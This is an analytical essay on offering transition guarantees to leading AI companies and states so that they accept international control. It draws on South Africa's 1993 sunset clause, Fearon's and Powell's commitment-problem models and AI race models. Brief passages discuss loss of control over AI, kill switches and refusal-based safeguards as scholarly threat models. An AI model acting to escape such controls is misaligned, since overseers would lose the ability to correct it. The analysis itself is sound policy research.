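# Guarantees to leading AI companies and states in return for accepting international control

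## The proposal and the parties whose consent it needs

Under international control of artificial intelligence, several states would jointly limit, inspect or own the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The companies and states that now lead in frontier AI (the incumbents) would lose freedom of action, and nobody can force all of them to accept this. One way to win their consent is a transition guarantee, a promise of position, money or legal protection that the founders of a new order make to an incumbent in return for accepting it. Outgoing rulers have taken such promises before, with uneven results. The model here is South Africa, where the white-minority government gave up power in 1994 under a deal that included five years of shared government and job protection for its officials.

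### South Africa's sunset clause

The National Party had governed South Africa since 1948 and had built the apartheid system. By 1992 it was negotiating with the African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement led by Nelson Mandela. The offer to share government came from the ANC's side, floated in a discussion paper by Joe Slovo, national chairperson of the South African Communist Party, an ANC ally. *Winning democracy in South Africa* (Dixon 1992) reported that Slovo proposed a "sunset clause", meaning a term that lapses on a stated date or event. Under it, the parties would have to share power for a fixed number of years, with places in the executive in proportion to votes. He also proposed that a new government should honour the contracts of civil servants, police and soldiers, or pay them to retire.

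Slovo told The Independent that he started from the view that neither side had won the long confrontation, so neither would surrender at the negotiating table. According to We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause*, he also recognised that the ANC had no civil service ready to take over, and that the existing one could sabotage a government that shut it out. In February 1993 the ANC's executive endorsed a unity government of up to five years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Accord Endorsed by ANC* (1993), regional leaders who thought this too generous accepted it after assurances that minority parties would not be able to paralyse the government.

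The interim constitution of the Republic of South Africa (1993) turned the offer into law. It took effect on 27 April 1994, during the first election open to citizens of all races. Any party with at least 80 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could name an Executive Deputy President. If fewer than two parties reached 80, the two largest would each name one, so the National Party could count on the post even after a bad result, as long as it came second. (It won 82 seats.)

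A party with at least 20 seats could claim cabinet posts in proportion to its strength. The quota for one ministry was the total seats of all participating parties divided by the number of ministries plus one, and a party received a ministry for each full quota it held. The ANC had 252 seats, the National Party 82 and the Zulu-based Inkatha Freedom Party 43, a total of 377. With 27 ministries, the quota was 377 ÷ 28, or 13.46 seats, which entitled the parties to 18, 6 and 3 ministries respectively.

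These posts carried less power than it might seem. The president had the final say on which ministries each party received, and party leaders had the final say on which of their members filled them. The president had to consult his deputies on policy, and the cabinet had to work in a "consensus-seeking spirit" while governing effectively. Early in 1993 the ANC had envisaged that a presidential decision would need the support of two-thirds of the cabinet. The constitution's chapter on the executive contains no such rule. The rule would have changed little, because the ANC held exactly two-thirds of the 30 places, with the president, one deputy president and 18 ministers.

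The National Party did get a firm date. The interim constitution listed principles that the final constitution had to satisfy, and one of them kept this form of government in place until 30 April 1999. Parliament could not amend the principles, and a new Constitutional Court had to certify that the final text complied with them.

Officials received separate promises. Anyone the state employed when the constitution took effect kept their job, and the salary that counted towards their pension could not fall below its existing level. If Parliament changed the pension laws to an official's disadvantage, the benefits already earned had to keep their real value. Nobody could change an official's retirement age without their consent. Ordinary law could still change other terms of employment, and the new government could merge and reorganise departments. A commission under a judge could also reverse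 improper contracts, promotions and benefits that officials had received between 27 April 1993 and 30 September 1994, a sensible guard against an outgoing government enriching its staff.

The National Party left the government before its guarantee ran out. The final constitution passed on 8 May 1996 with National Party votes, which the ANC needed because it lacked a two-thirds majority, according to the Los Angeles Times' *De Klerk to Pull Party Out of S. African Government*. The next day F. W. de Klerk, the party's leader and a deputy president, announced that he and his six ministers would leave on 30 June, almost three years early. His main reason, according to The Independent's *National Party steps out of SA coalition*, was that the new constitution did not provide for power-sharing after 1999. He added, in remarks in Deseret News' *National Party pulls out of Mandela's government*,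 that his party's influence in the government had been declining for some time.

According to South African History Online, Roelf Meyer, another leading National Party figure, gave the example of Trevor Manuel's appointment as finance minister, which he said Mandela had told de Klerk about but not consulted him on. If Meyer was right, Mandela had neglected his duty to consult under the interim constitution, although his decision would have prevailed anyway for a minister from his own party. Mandela (1996), in *Mandela Statement on NP's Withdrawal*, described the party's exit more favourably, as a sign that a young democracy had come of age and needed a vigorous opposition. Inkatha's ministers stayed on, but *Powersharing Transitional Government*, part of the University of Notre Dame's Peace Accords Matrix, a record of how peace agreements fared, dates the end of power-sharing to 1996.

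De Klerk gave up the promised posts himself, rather than having them taken back by the ANC. The ANC needed the National Party's votes until 8 May but not afterwards, so three more years of guaranteed ministries would have given the National Party little say over policy. The timing suggests this was one reason he left, but it cannot be the only one, since insiders also told the Los Angeles Times that quarrels over the party's direction had pushed him out. This matters for AI because a guarantee can remain legally intact after the reason to listen to its holder disappears.

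### Why a party that could hold on might accept

In 1992 the National Party could have gone on ruling. The ANC conceded in *Negotiations* (1992), a strategy paper that its executive adopted that November, that the government still commanded vast state and military resources and the support of powerful economic interests, while the ANC had little money and few arms.

The government's prospects were poor. Its fallback, meaning what a party could secure for itself by refusing or leaving a deal, was to rule for some more years over a worsening economy while gradually losing the support of the civil service and parts of the security forces. An incumbent in that position has more to bargain with today than it will have next year. It can rationally accept a smaller share than it now holds if that share is worth more than what holding on would bring over the years it cares about, and if it believes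 the other side will keep its promises.

The ANC faced a similar problem. Its leaders judged that holding out for a negotiated surrender would be slow and would badly harm the country, and Slovo told his critics there was no guarantee the balance of forces would be better in two years.

The promises to officials followed from a different calculation, about individuals. The ANC's leaders reasoned that if the change only made things worse for people in the army, the police and the civil service, those people would be easy recruits for anyone who wanted to wreck it. Pallo Jordan, a member of the ANC's National Working Committee, disagreed, arguing that keeping such officials on would be like "building its own funeral pyre", because they would undermine the new order from inside and lenient treatment would embolden them. Slovo granted that minority parties might try sabotage, but argued that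 a fresh electoral mandate and an organised public would help to contain it, and that decent terms would split moderates from the hard right. An AI agreement that brings former rivals into one organisation would face the same argument, since those rivals would arrive with expertise, and perhaps with copies of their models.

One large difference from the South African case makes the AI proposal harder to agree on. The National Party expected to grow weaker, whereas a company or state that leads in AI may expect to grow stronger, perhaps very quickly. If so, its position without a deal improves each year, and the same offer looks steadily worse. An offer like the South African one would appeal mainly to leading companies and states that doubt their lead will last or fear what they are building.

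### The four offers

A *guaranteed role* is a place in the new order that does not depend on the other members' later goodwill. De Klerk's deputy presidency was one. In AI, it might be a seat for each leading company on the board of a joint project (a single AI development programme that several governments own or oversee), or the right to run part of the project's research for five years.

*Compensation* is money for what the incumbent loses. In South Africa, it took the form of protected salaries and pensions. Governments could pay an AI company for its trained models, for data centres that an agreement leaves idle, or for profits it will no longer earn. They could also promise its researchers a minimum salary, which would be closer to what the ANC did.

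With *equity*, the incumbent receives a share in the ownership or income of the new body and so gains if it prospers. A company might exchange its frontier AI business for shares in the joint project. The interim constitution gave existing owners no such stake in the new government's success. Its closest provision was the property clause, which protected what they already had by allowing the state to expropriate property only for public purposes and with compensation that the owner accepted or a court found just and equitable.

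A *time-limited veto* is a right to block decisions that ends on a stated date or event. For example, until 2035 the United States and China might each have the power to stop any training run above an agreed size. South Africa is a poor precedent because the ANC refused to grant such a veto. Its leaders accepted a unity government only on condition that losing parties could not paralyse it, an arrangement they described as fundamentally different from entrenched minority vetoes. The National Party instead got the right to be present and to hear proposals early.

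All four offers can carry a sunset clause, but choosing when it takes effect is harder for AI than it was for South Africa, which could count five years from the first sitting of parliament. Five years from the start of a joint AI project might end before anything important has happened, or well after it. The clause could instead take effect when independent evaluators first judge a system to be superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields), but the parties would then argue over whether this had happened just when the answer mattered most to them.

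### Who has to agree

International control could be a joint project or a pause agreement, which would halt or cap frontier AI development for a time. A party may lose quite different things under each.

| Party | Gives up under a joint project | Gives up under a pause agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US companies (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) | Control of their best models, research plans and key staff; exclusive sale of frontier systems | The right to train stronger systems; a lead that rivals can close by catching up to the cap |
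| Their investors and lenders | An open-ended claim on profits, in exchange for a fixed payment or a share in a public body | Returns that depend on the next generation of models; income from data centres that stand idle |
| US government | Sole authority over the leading companies; secrecy and any military lead that rests on it | The chance to widen its lead; freedom from foreign inspection of its data centres |
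| Chinese government | An independent national programme; secrecy about its progress | The chance to overtake; freedom from foreign inspection of its data centres |
| States in the chip supply chain (Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan) | Free choice of customers, if the project takes priority for advanced chips | Sales of advanced chips and of the machines that make them |

A pause would affect leaders and followers differently. A cap at the level of today's best systems would stop the leader but let everyone else catch up, while a freeze on every developer at its current level would require followers to give up their chance to do so. Washington and Beijing would therefore disagree about the design of a pause even if both wanted one.

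Investors cannot sign a treaty, but they can vote against a restructuring, sue over a takeover or stop financing a company that agrees to one. Limits on computing power would be hard to enforce without the cooperation of the chip states, which are easy to overlook because they do not lead in AI models. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Taiwan has another reason to be cautious, since some of its strategists think the world's dependence on its factories helps protect it from attack. To win these states' consent, an agreement might have to compensate them for lost sales and offer Taiwan something closer to a security promise.

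### A company yielding to a state, and a state yielding to other states

South Africa had one handover, inside one country. An AI agreement would need two kinds of consent, and the analogy tends to merge them.

In the company bargain, the company yields to a state that already has authority over it. The government can tax the company, license it, restrict its exports or, within constitutional limits, take its property. What the company can expect without a deal therefore depends largely on what its government would do, and on how well the company can lobby or move abroad. If the government later breaks the agreement, the company can go to court, and a court can value much of its loss in money. The danger for the company is that a later legislature will change the law.

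In the bargain between states, a leading state yields to other states, and no court above them can seize assets or compel payment. A promise between states holds while the others can punish a breach. If AI shifts power quickly, the state that gains may no longer have a reason to honour a rival's seat or veto. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot trust the other to keep its promise after growing more powerful.

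South Africa's settlement resembled a deal with a state in some ways and a deal with a company in others. The incumbent was a government, like those in Washington and Beijing, but the two sides shared a treasury and a constitution and were subject to the same court, as a company and its government are. The National Party also handed over the army, whereas a state that joined an AI agreement would keep its armed forces and probably most of its technical knowledge. Its partners would therefore have as much reason to fear a broken promise as it would.

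The same offers do not all work for both companies and states. Compensation suits companies, since the US Treasury can settle American shareholders' claims without involving any foreign government. But paying those shareholders gives Beijing nothing. Equity in a joint project would make an American company a co-owner with the Chinese state, which either government might refuse to allow. A veto makes some sense for a state, but giving one to a company would let its board overrule governments.

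The two bargains also depend on each other. Washington cannot pledge models, engineers and data centres to a joint project while private companies control them, so it would have to reach a deal with those companies before or during its talks with Beijing. The companies would want to know whether Chinese developers faced the same limits before saying what they wanted in return. Chinese developers would make their own bargain with Beijing, probably on worse terms, since they are less able to refuse or sue.

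## Bargaining theory: why promises fail when power shifts quickly

### Fearon's and Powell's models

The value of a transition guarantee depends on what the party that gave it will want to do once it has grown stronger. Political scientists encountered this problem when trying to explain war. Because war is destructive, both sides would do better to settle in advance on terms that reflect their chances of winning. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders still fail to settle. One reason is that each side knows its own strength and resolve better than its opponent does, and can gain by bluffing. But even when neither side has private information, a commitment problem can prevent a settlement, because one side will later be strong enough to break the agreement and will gain by doing so.

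In Fearon's model of this, states A and B divide something worth 1 in every period, for ever. Each period A demands a share, and B either accepts what is left or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. A's chance of winning is p₁ today and rises to p₂ in the next period, where it stays. After that rise, A will demand as much as B will bear, which leaves B no better off than if it fought. A may promise today to ask for less later, but nobody can hold it to that. The most it can do for B is to demand nothing in the first period, while it is still weak. B does better to fight at once if

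δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here c is the loss B suffers from fighting a war, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the present value of a gain of 1 that arrives one period later. If B cares almost as much about the future as about the present, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to zero. Even a small expected rise in A's power is then enough to cause war, because B would suffer the loss from war once but would live under the worse bargain for ever.

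The declining state, B, "fears the peace it will have to accept", in Fearon's words, rather than a later attack by A. His example is 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia could have promised never to press Austria there, but Austria could not have enforced the promise once Russia had rearmed, so there was no point in making it. Fearon does not claim that this alone caused the war, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

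Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed how far the mechanism reaches. He built on his own result of 2004, which covered coups, transitions to democracy, long civil wars and governments that shield a policy from their successors. In all of these, the parties are dividing a stream of benefits and cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Each of them can also use some form of power to lock in a share, at the price of destroying part of the total. Write V for the value of the whole stream, and M₁(t) and M₂(t) for what each side could lock in at time t. If side 1 is growing stronger, bargaining fails when

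δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > V − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left-hand side measures how much side 1's power grows in one period. The right-hand side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not using force. If war would destroy a tenth of the value and both sides are patient, Powell's condition holds once side 1's chance of winning rises by a little over 11 percentage points in one period.

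Two sides could bargain over supremacy in AI even if it cannot be shared. Powell argues that rivals for an indivisible prize could draw lots for it, with odds that match their chances in a war. Both would be better off on average because they would avoid the costs of war. The obstacle is enforcement, because the loser of the draw could refuse to accept the result, like a company that agrees to arbitration and then ignores the award.

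Both models assume a party can lock something in permanently by refusing today. South Africa's National Party could not, so it could accept promises it only half believed. An AI company or state that thinks it is close to superintelligence may believe it could lock in nearly everything by refusing.

### A worked example

Suppose an incumbent and the founders of a new order are dividing a total value of 1, of which 0.2 arrives now and 0.8 later. If the incumbent refuses the deal and tries to get its way alone, it has a 0.7 chance of getting everything but loses 0.1 in the attempt. Refusing is therefore worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the incumbent on average, and it will reject any deal worth less.

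The founders can hand over all of the 0.2 today, but the 0.8 does not exist yet. When it arrives, they will concede only as much as the incumbent could then get by refusing. Suppose the incumbent's chance of prevailing has fallen to 0.6 by then. Refusing would get it 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 of the remaining value, so today it can count on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. That equals its fallback, so it is just willing to accept.

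If the incumbent's chance will instead fall to 0.3, it can count on only 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, and it refuses. Promising more, say 0.7, would not help, because the incumbent would know that the founders will have no reason to honour anything above 0.36.

Collateral would help. The promisor places assets beyond its own control, and the other side receives them if the promisor breaks the promise. The founders would need to put up assets worth 0.24 to credibly promise the incumbent 0.4 out of the later value, when its own strength would win it only 0.16. Breaking the promise would save them 0.24 but lose them collateral worth the same amount, so they would gain nothing.

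The founders in this example dictate the later terms, as the stronger state does in Fearon's model. Powell's condition is more favorable to the incumbent. It allows a later promise of up to whatever remains after the rising side receives its fallback, so the incumbent can keep everything the two sides save by not fighting later. If a later fight would also reduce the founders' payoff by a tenth of what is at stake, the figures change as follows.

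| | Later chance 0.6 | Later chance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's fallback today | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Most it can count on if the founders dictate later terms | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Most it can count on under Powell's cap | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Collateral needed | None | 0.08 to 0.24 |

Under Powell's cap, the incumbent accepts if its later chance stays at 0.4 or above, but it needs at least 0.6 if the founders dictate the terms. A real negotiation would probably put the threshold somewhere between the two.

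The same loss of power can prevent a deal if it happens quickly but not if it happens slowly, because a slow loss lets the incumbent collect more value first. Suppose the incumbent's chance still falls to 0.3, but so slowly that half of the total value arrives before the fall. Even if the founders dictate the later terms, the incumbent can count on 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so it accepts without any collateral.

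### The company's bargain and the state's

A company that hands its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its chips to a joint project gives up its means of refusing later demands. Powell discusses concessions like this, which strengthen the other side and lead to further demands. His examples include the Golan Heights in 1967 and Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. In terms of the worked example, the company's later chance drops to about zero, and its own strength secures it only the 0.2 it receives at the start. Keeping a copy of the weights in a safe would not change this for long, since the project's newer models would soon make it obsolete.

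The company can still go to court, so money and tradable shares should survive the handover better than a seat on the board, which could end up like F. W. de Klerk's deputy presidency. A company worried about broken promises would ask for most of its payment on the day of the handover, or would transfer its chips in stages and stop if a payment did not arrive.

A leading state that hosts the project's data centres is in almost the opposite position. The machines are on its territory, its police and army control access to them, and many of the engineers live there. It keeps its fallback after joining the project, and that fallback may improve as other members send money and chips. So the promise in doubt is the host's assurance to the other members that they will keep their access and votes once the systems are good enough for the host to do without them.

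A follower might have a 0.4 chance of getting its way alone today but only a 0.1 chance later, with the same costs as before. Its fallback today is 0.3. Refusing later would gain it nothing, so it can count on at most the 0.2 it receives now, and it stays out. The host has to provide the 0.1 in collateral that would bring it in. South Africa's guarantees went to the side that was giving up power, but here the incumbent would also have to give guarantees, perhaps larger than those it receives.

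One remedy Fearon suggests is for the rising side to give away or limit the sources of its new strength. Under the old European custom of "compensation", a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which in his reading made them less inclined to attack it. A joint project could do something similar by spreading its data centres over several countries, or by sharing kill switches and splitting model weights.

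A pause agreement would change where the commitment problem arises. If everyone obeyed a freeze, relative power would hardly shift, and promises would be easier to keep while the freeze lasted. Under a cap at today's best level, the leader would become the declining party and would worry whether the followers would still respect the cap once they had caught up.

Powell also describes a reason for conflict that does not depend on a shift in power. A state may prefer to fight if the cost of guarding the status quo year after year exceeds the expected cost of removing the threat. Under a long pause, each side would have to pay for inspectors and for keeping its own programme ready to restart, and these costs could eventually make leaving seem cheaper than staying.

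### Five years at the pace of AI

South Africa's parties could guess roughly how the balance between them would look in 1999, but AI development is much harder to predict five years ahead. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half of the time. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. Anthropic (2026) gave roughly four months in *When AI builds itself*, and the UK AI Security Institute (2026) gave 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time.

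If the length of task that AI systems can handle doubles every seven months, it grows nearly 400-fold over a five-year guarantee. If it doubles every four months, it grows about 33,000-fold. Systems that can handle 16-hour tasks today would be succeeded by ones that handle tasks of about three working years at the slower rate, or more than 250 working years at the faster one. The second figure is an extrapolation, not a forecast. The choice of a date matters because the change that takes five years at the slower rate takes less than three at the faster one.

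Task length does not measure a country's power. The models of Fearon and Powell use each side's chance of prevailing, which depends on its rival's capabilities as well as its own, and on armed forces, factories, energy and allies. If American and Chinese systems improve at the same pace, 15 doublings of task length might leave the balance between the two countries unchanged. A much smaller improvement could upset it if only one country had it and it happened to expose the other's submarines. Nobody has a reliable way to convert doublings into a fall in a side's chance of prevailing from 0.7 to 0.3.

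Evidence from 2026 also suggests that progress may be slower than the four-month figure implies. METR has since cut its values for recent models by up to 20%, and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the top of the curve is largely guesswork. A data insight from the research institute Epoch AI (2026) found that its index of general capability has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, which is fast but not accelerating. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) read OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as flat.

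If the sceptics are right, a five-year guarantee would cover a period in which the incumbent could still expect others to need it, and the calculation would be closer to the case in which half the value arrives before power shifts. But the parties must choose the term before they know whether the sceptics are right. A leader that privately expects fast progress has an incentive to argue for a long guarantee with a fixed end date, because it expects to be able to ignore the guarantee.

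### Preventive war

A state that expects to lose under any available deal may go to war rather than simply stay out of the deal. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) name war as one of three dangers of an AI race between the United States and China, along with America losing the race and humanity losing control of the systems. They note that states have gone to war in the past to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

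They also see several reasons why this might not happen with AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not work, since it is unclear whether cyber sabotage could destroy a rival's programme. Both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking a nuclear war over an activity that looks harmless from outside. The advantage may also be an illusion. Rendall and colleagues cite a later essay in which Fearon argues that a nuclear power could protect its deterrent with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

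However, they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would be most likely if one country could see that its rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Tension over Taiwan and its chip factories might also start a crisis.

The passage is short, puts no number on the risk, and comes from a paper mostly about loss of control, but it fits Fearon's model closely. *Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the run-up to superintelligence brings a significant risk of war for both of Fearon's reasons, above all the commitment problem. Bluffing could make matters worse, since AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles and each side may misjudge how far ahead the other is.

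The less dramatic consequence may matter more for a transition guarantee. A follower that nothing could reassure would use its bargaining power early, by racing, stealing models or holding back chips, and a joint project would never form.

### Whether a leader can bind itself

The leader might be able to make its promise believable. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could do this if it expected to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way indefinitely by every available means. They doubt that AI will make such an advantage possible, but rivals who believed it possible might strike first. They study a narrow promise, that the United States would not use its advantage to threaten another country's survival. Promising a veto or a share of income would require more of the leader, but the enforcement problem is the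 same.

Patell and Guest see two obstacles. The power shift may be so large that penalties which look heavy today become trivial. There may also be a "type shift", in which the people in charge change, or the same people change their minds when domination comes within reach.

The paper's formal model has a leader who is secretly either restrained or aggressive. The leader sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, which would cost each side c. If there is no war, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. The paper compares four kinds of costly signal.

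- **Tying hands** means accepting a cost that falls due only if the leader breaks its word, such as public disgrace. It works only if the cost is at least as large as an aggressive leader's gain from exploiting its advantage. The collateral in the worked example followed the same rule, since 0.24 was exactly what the founders would have gained by cheating. With a large enough penalty, the rival need not know which kind of leader it faces, because both would behave. Disgrace is unlikely to be large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other governments would have little hold over a country that no longer needed them.
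- **Sunk costs** are paid at once, whatever happens later. They fail as reassurance because an aggressive leader has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, and will pay just as readily.
- **Instalment costs** fall due later, again whatever the leader does, like the upkeep of a foreign base. They fail for the same reason.
- **Reducible costs** are paid at the start, and the leader recovers them by keeping its promise. They face the same test of size as tying hands, but Patell and Guest consider them among the more promising signals because they do not depend on anyone's outrage.

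A bolder approach, called a foreclosure guarantee, would remove the option of attack. The leader might build only AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them even when ordered to. But developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably, and rivals would have to verify both that the known systems are safe and that no secret ones exist. A harmless-looking system could still help invent a new weapon or design a successor without the restriction. A restriction strong enough to pass from one generation of systems to the next would also make it harder for developers to correct a system whose goals turned out to be wrong.

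Patell and Guest then turn to measures that Washington could begin soon. Diplomacy gives rivals some evidence of American intentions and channels for negotiating something firmer, but private assurances are weak evidence because a government loses nothing by giving them. Washington could have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how they want their AI to behave. This would be a useful signal, although training does not always produce the behaviour a specification describes. Chips with built-in limits might prevent AI systems from gaining certain abilities, but could take several years to develop.

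They also propose changes to American institutions. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and the government could publish rules on who may use a model whose restrictions have been removed. The Pentagon could tell more members of Congress about its most secret weapons programmes, at least those involving AI-designed weapons. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, but the law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict partly as a combat operation lasting more than a week, while a strike with AI-designed weapons might be over in an afternoon and involve no soldiers. Any of these steps might also alarm rivals by suggesting that new weapons were on the way.

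Three more speculative mechanisms come closer to real collateral.

Under an **escrow** arrangement, the United States would place assets with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its promise. If the assets were returned on a fixed date, it could wait until then to break the promise. Patell and Guest therefore suggest housing many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips after a breach. The amount is hard to set, because a sum that Congress would accept today might mean little to a country made rich by AI. A strong enough state might also take the assets back by force, though it would have to do this at the same moment it attacked its rival.

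**Active shields** are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to be sure that nobody could remove the constraint, and that these weapons made up enough of the arsenal to matter. They would also have to be sure that neither side could trick the sensors into registering a false attack or missing a real one. A simpler limit, such as a missile that disables itself over another country's territory, would be easier to agree on because the weapon only has to detect its own location.

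**Automatic degradation** would lock or destroy important American assets if sensors detected an American first strike. The nearest precedent is the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, under which United Nations sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm could be disastrous, but a dominant state could exploit any way of cancelling the penalty. The United States could also build new systems outside the scheme.

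Patell and Guest's conclusions depend on the rival. If a rival is confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it, a believable commitment is difficult, but a package of several measures might achieve one, given great political effort and technical breakthroughs. They think Washington is very unlikely to accept the strongest mechanisms today, and they are not sure that it should.

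If the rival is uncertain, much less assurance is needed. It may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that Washington would abuse it. It may also expect to catch up, in which case the promise only has to hold until then. Making it somewhat more confident could be enough to keep it from attacking. They consider this the more realistic case.

Their treatment of changing intentions shows how small that margin can be. Suppose a rival believes there is a probability p that a restrained leader will turn aggressive. If the rival would lose c from war today and V_B from exploitation, it should hold back from war only if p is no greater than c/V_B. If exploitation would be 50 times as bad as war today, the rival can tolerate at most a 2% chance. Any five-year American guarantee will span at least one presidential election, which could change American intentions.

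Rivals' uncertainty about a leader's capabilities also tends to fade. A rival that doubts American capabilities in 2026 may have seen them demonstrated by 2029, and measures that would have satisfied it earlier may no longer be enough. A leader that wants to rely on modest commitments has to make them while its rivals are still unsure, when its own politicians will see the least reason to do so.

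## Race models: whether a guaranteed share slows the leaders

Besides helping to win an incumbent's consent, a transition guarantee might make a race safer. If both sides know that the loser will receive part of the prize, they have less to fear from coming second and less reason to deploy a system before they know it is safe. This section first considers how large this effect might be if the winner pays what it promised, leaving aside the commitment problem.

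### Two states and one deployment

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Tan starts from real-options theory, which treats an investment that a firm can postpone as something like a financial option. Investing now gives up the chance to learn more first, so waiting is usually better when the outcome is very uncertain. A rival makes waiting less attractive, because it may take the market first.

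In Tan's model, waiting also gives developers time for safety research. After time τ, the chance that the system does what the developers intend is π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is how fast they learn. If λ is 0.2 a year, π reaches about 0.8 after eight years of research.

Let V be the value of a safe AGI, I the cost of deploying it, D the loss each state suffers if it is unsafe, and S the share of the value that goes to the state that did not deploy. The payoffs are:

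Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same for both, so it drops out when a state compares leading with following. A state deploys once leading is worth more, which happens when V passes the preemption threshold:

V_P* = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

D does not appear in this formula, so a worse disaster does not delay deployment. It does raise the value at which the leader breaks even, (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between the two values the "suicide region". In this range, a state deploys at an expected loss because it thinks its rival would otherwise do so, and both would be better off if neither had deployed. Tan concludes that a serious AI accident would not stop the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

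The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if a state holds back, its rival will deploy at once with the same risk of disaster. If the state could trust its rival to wait, holding back would be worth zero, and it would deploy only when the expected value of deploying was at least zero. Tan partly agrees. He thinks the leader could take its time if monitoring showed its rival to be years behind, but he expects a sprint once monitoring showed the rival getting close. He also cites a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan's result therefore describes a race already under way without a working pause agreement, and is poor evidence that such an agreement could not work.

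His thresholds also come from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment. He does not calculate the value of the option to wait, so negotiators cannot use the model to estimate how many years a given share would delay deployment.

### How large the share has to be

Suppose deployment costs 1, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each state 20. Together, the two states break even when V is 11.25, whatever the share, because sharing only moves value between them.

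| Loser's share S | Value at which a state deploys to pre-empt its rival | Value at which the leader breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.56 | 6.94 |
| 0.2 | 2.08 | 7.81 |
| 0.3 | 3.13 | 8.93 |
| 0.4 | 6.25 | 10.42 |
| 0.44 | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| 0.5 | Never | 12.50 |

Small shares achieve very little. Promising the loser 10% raises the trigger from 1.25 to 1.56, and even 30% leaves it far below 11.25. Up to about 30%, sharing slightly widens the suicide region, because giving away part of the prize raises the leader's break-even value faster than it raises the trigger. Deployment still happens later than without sharing.

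Tan's formula for the share that closes the region is

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

which is 4/9, or about 44%, in this example. If a disaster would cost each state only 2, a share of 22% would be enough. If it would cost 200, the share would have to be 49%. For a disaster on the scale of human extinction, the winner would have to give up practically half.

If the guaranteed share is exactly half, neither state has an incentive to pre-empt the other, because both gain equally from a safe system and the one that deploys it also bears the cost. But neither would deploy even a perfectly safe system, since each would wait for the other to bear that cost. Tan regards some excess caution as a useful margin for error, because nobody knows the true risk and the benefits lost through delay can be recovered. A joint project could avoid this waiting by dividing the cost of deployment as well as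 the proceeds.

Tan also proposes that the leader post collateral, which it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. Without any sharing, the collateral would have to be worth 2D, twice the cost of a global catastrophe, which in the example is 40 times the cost of deployment. He concedes that no company or state could post that much. By his formula, a 30% share for the loser would reduce the collateral to 13 times the cost of deployment, so the two measures work better together than either does alone.

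### The Windfall Clause

Tan suggests that a Windfall Clause could provide the share. According to the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*, the idea first appeared in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) developed it into a binding pledge by AI companies to give away part of their profits if these ever reached roughly 1% of the world's economic output.

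Their illustrative terms work like tax brackets. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that. A company whose profits equalled 2% of world output would give away about a tenth of them. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing.

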